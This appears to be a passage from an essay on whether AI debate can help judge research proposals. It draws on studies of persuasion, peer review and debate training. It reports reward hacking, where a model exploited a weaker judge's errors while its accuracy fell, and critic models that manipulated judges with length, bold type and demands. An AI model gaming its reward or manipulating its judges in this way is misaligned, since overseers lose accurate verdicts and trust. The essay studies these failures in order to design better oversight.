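The most basic objection is that argument can't reveal what nobody has observed. Irving and colleagues write that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. They also note that their method for debating a long simulation works only if the simulation is deterministic. A claim that a project will transform its field is a forecast about an unpredictable process. Debaters who disagree about it aren't lying, so neither can catch the other in a lie.

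Even when one side is wrong, its opponent may not be able to show where. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater builds a long chain of reasoning with an error somewhere in it, and the honest debater can only guess which step is false. A case for a research programme often consists of many uncertain steps, so a debater could easily make an argument like this by accident.

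AI systems are also very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations about British policy. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a debater raised people's agreement with a position by 8.3 points out of 100, and talking to an AI raised it by 4.6 points more than that. AI systems also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers.

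Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far it moved people better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners felt that the speaker had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

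This is a strong warning about consultancy but a weaker one about debate, because nobody in these conversations argued the other side. An opponent can point out false claims, although it must do so faster than the first system can make them. The persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading would help a funder who waited before deciding, but not one who acted on a verdict the same day.

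People who are unsure seem to be the easiest to mislead. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones if the listener had little confidence. Arguments for false claims were less persuasive only when the listener was already confident of the truth, which a judge of research directions seldom will be. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that people who think an AI knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they shouldn't.

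### Reasons for optimism

Human reviewers miss flaws, such as the errors that only one of two NeurIPS committees noticed. An opponent in a debate has more reason to look for them, because finding a flaw can win the debate, while a reviewer gains little from another hour of checking.

Competition also seems to make persuasion more useful to judges. Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive arguments their models produced, without telling the models or the selection method which answer was right. Verdicts became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Debate improved accuracy because the selection strengthened arguments for the correct answer more than arguments for the wrong one. These tests used AI judges and verified quotations, so the result may not hold for arguments about future discoveries.

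Debaters can also split a question about research into parts, some of which a judge can check. Suppose two systems debate whether to fund a new battery material. They may disagree about whether another laboratory has reproduced the first result, whether the material survives 500 charging cycles, whether a factory could make it for the stated price, and whether other scientists would build on it. The judge can look up whether the result was reproduced and could pay for a test of the charging cycles. The other two are forecasts, though an engineer's estimate would reduce the uncertainty about the price. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) develops this kind of debate, in which the systems divide a hard problem into simpler ones.

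Judging the parts may also reduce the influence of style. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, report that free-form judgments of research ideas shift with the ideas' style and the order in which they appear. In their benchmark, models write proposals that an experiment could prove wrong, and the proposals are compared blind in both orders. The differences between models came from the quality of the proposed tests rather than from fluent writing.

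Splitting won't remove all judgment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this point about AI safety research, where people still have to make some hard-to-define judgments after dividing up the work, though the hope is that these will be easier. For the battery, someone must still weigh a 70% chance of a modest result against a 10% chance of a large one.

A small experiment can partly reveal an outcome that the judge would otherwise have to guess. Before deciding, the judge could ask both systems for a small test on which they predict different results, and run it. *rTaste* (2026) suggests that current AI agents would need help choosing such a test. It had agents propose five inexpensive experiments each, and found no evidence that the one an agent chose was better than the one it had written first. In a debate, though, the opponent would help choose the test, and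 people would see the result.

Finally, the judge only has to choose better than whatever would otherwise make the choice. If panels pick the better of two funded grants 53% of the time and debate raised that to 56%, the correlation between verdicts and outcomes would double, from about 0.09 to about 0.19. But reliably detecting that improvement would take about 4,300 choices with debate and 4,300 without it, all followed until the results were in.

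Debate would also have to do better than cheaper methods. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models trained to predict which of two ideas will score better on a benchmark before anyone runs the experiments. A funder could use such a model without hiring a judge. The funder could also give the model's predictions to the debaters as evidence, and the judge would then need to know how often those predictions had been right.

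### Noise and bias when verdicts train a system

Judges' errors matter differently depending on how their verdicts are used. A funder may judge a few dozen debates and act on each verdict once. A developer who uses debate as Irving and colleagues intended would collect thousands of verdicts and use them to train a system to win debates.

Suppose a judge's score for a proposal is

score = 0.1 × quality + 0.3 × polish + noise

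The numbers are invented. Quality and polish are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The noise differs for each judge and has a standard deviation of 0.95. One judge's score then has a correlation of 0.10 with quality, close to the figure for NIH panels.

Averaging judges' scores helps a lot when a funder is choosing among finished proposals. The average of eight judges correlates with quality at 0.22, and the average of a very large number of judges correlates with it at 0.32. Adding more judges can't raise the correlation further, because they all favor polished proposals, and the average of a very large number correlates with polish at 0.95.

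Suppose a developer trains a system to raise its score. The noise averages out over thousands of verdicts, even with one judge for each, so it slows the learning without pushing it in the wrong direction. But a unit of polish always adds three times as much to the score as a unit of quality, so trading two units of quality for one of polish raises the score by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The system might make this trade by leaving out a caveat or overstating a preliminary result. Adding judges would not help, because the pooled verdict would still reward the trade, and more consistently.

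This has happened in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with a weaker language model as its judge. The reward for each solution was the average of eight independent verdicts from the judge. Rewards kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6% and then fell, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) describes a similar failure in models trained on their own verdicts.

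When a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge decided, accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate made up about 45% of the difference. The gain was only two points, but the stability matters more, because in research developers have no true answers that would reveal when accuracy has begun to fall.

The invented formula shows why an opponent might help. If two proposals compete, the gap between their scores is

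0.1 × (difference in quality) + 0.3 × (difference in polish) + noise

If equally skilled copies of one system argue for the two proposals, the difference in polish is close to zero, so it no longer matters how much weight judges give to polish. Pooling the verdicts of several judges can then remove the noise and leave the difference in quality. This is the best theoretical reason for combining debate with several judges.

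The two sides won't always argue equally well, though. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models debating subjective questions were more persuasive when they argued for the view they already held. If a model has absorbed a field's preference for established topics, it may argue better for those topics, and the judge's verdict would reflect that preference. Established topics also have more published facts to cite, and citing more facts is what persuaded people in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations.

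The opponent can also learn to manipulate the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every time. They had to limit it to 150 words, which also left it less room to explain a subtle flaw. In a blog post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critics that used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. They suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward will learn to exploit its flaws unless something in the process prevents this. They leave tasks such as open-ended research to future work.

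### Lessons for designing such debates

Peer review suggests several rules for running AI debates about research, some better supported than others. Researchers have already tried a few of them in debates about facts.

A judge could be asked to reject bad options instead of ranking good ones. The studies of peer review don't show that reviewers spot bad work better than good work. The better argument for this rule is that an opponent can point to a flaw already present in a plan, whereas the plan's promise depends on what happens later. Kenton and colleagues' critic argued only that a solution was wrong, but nobody seems to have tried this approach on research plans. Since critics have an incentive to object to everything, the judge would need a standard such as "would this flaw stop the project from answering its question?" Without one, unusual plans would probably fare worst, because they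 are the easiest to object to.

The Novo Nordisk data support choosing specialists as judges and giving less weight to their enthusiasm, but how much less is uncertain. Specialists scored generously there but harshly in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, so an organiser would have to estimate each judge's leniency from that judge's past scores.

Debate researchers have mostly recruited judges who don't know the subject, because they want to learn whether non-experts can supervise a system that knows more. Debate may help these judges most. Carro and colleagues report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate improves verdicts only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. A specialist might therefore gain less from a debate than an outsider and still give the better verdict. Researchers could test this by giving both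 groups the same debates. They couldn't treat experts' opinions as the right answers, as tests of supervision often do, because the accuracy of experts' forecasts is itself in doubt.

The evidence is better for having judges record their scores before they talk to each other, because grant reviewers shift towards scores they are shown, even invented ones. In a study of debates by Carro and colleagues, some judges read a debate, recorded a verdict, and then discussed it in groups of two to four. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) describes a similar rule for AI agents that generate research ideas, in which the agents independently rank anonymous, shuffled problems before they debate a proposal.

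A verdict recorded before the debate is also useful because it shows how far the arguments moved the judge. If nearly every judge moves towards the longer or more fluent side, the organiser can tell that something may be wrong without knowing the right answer.

Several judges are better than one if their errors differ. Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into group votes, and accuracy after the debate was 62.5% with simple voting and 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. This is about what we'd expect if the judges were independent, since three people who are each right 61% of the time will have a correct majority about 66% of the time. The same researchers found no reliable gain from using seven AI judges instead of three. When all the judges were copies of one model and most had the same false belief, the majority kept the error. Panels of different models improved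 after discussion, but the models also had different invented personalities, so either difference could be the cause. For debates about research, these results are a reason to choose judges from several fields rather than more judges from one.

The last lesson is to spread the money, or draw lots among the remaining options. Nobody appears to have combined this with debate. An organiser could fund an option outright when the judges are confident and draw lots when they aren't. Carro and colleagues' judges were right 75% of the time when they were at least 85% sure, but only 28% of their verdicts were that confident. Those verdicts were more reliable than the rest, but the judges were still overconfident, as Rahman and colleagues' judges were. Confidence about a forecast may be less informative than confidence about a fact, so the threshold for funding an option outright would need testing.

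A lottery would also limit the reward for polish, because extra persuasion wouldn't help a debater once its option had passed the screen. This works only if the screen is hard to pass by polish alone, and the recent European fellowship scores give reason to doubt that. If the judges' preferences among the remaining options were informative, as NIH scores are, drawing lots would also lead to worse choices on average. But the funder would see how options that the judges liked less turned out.
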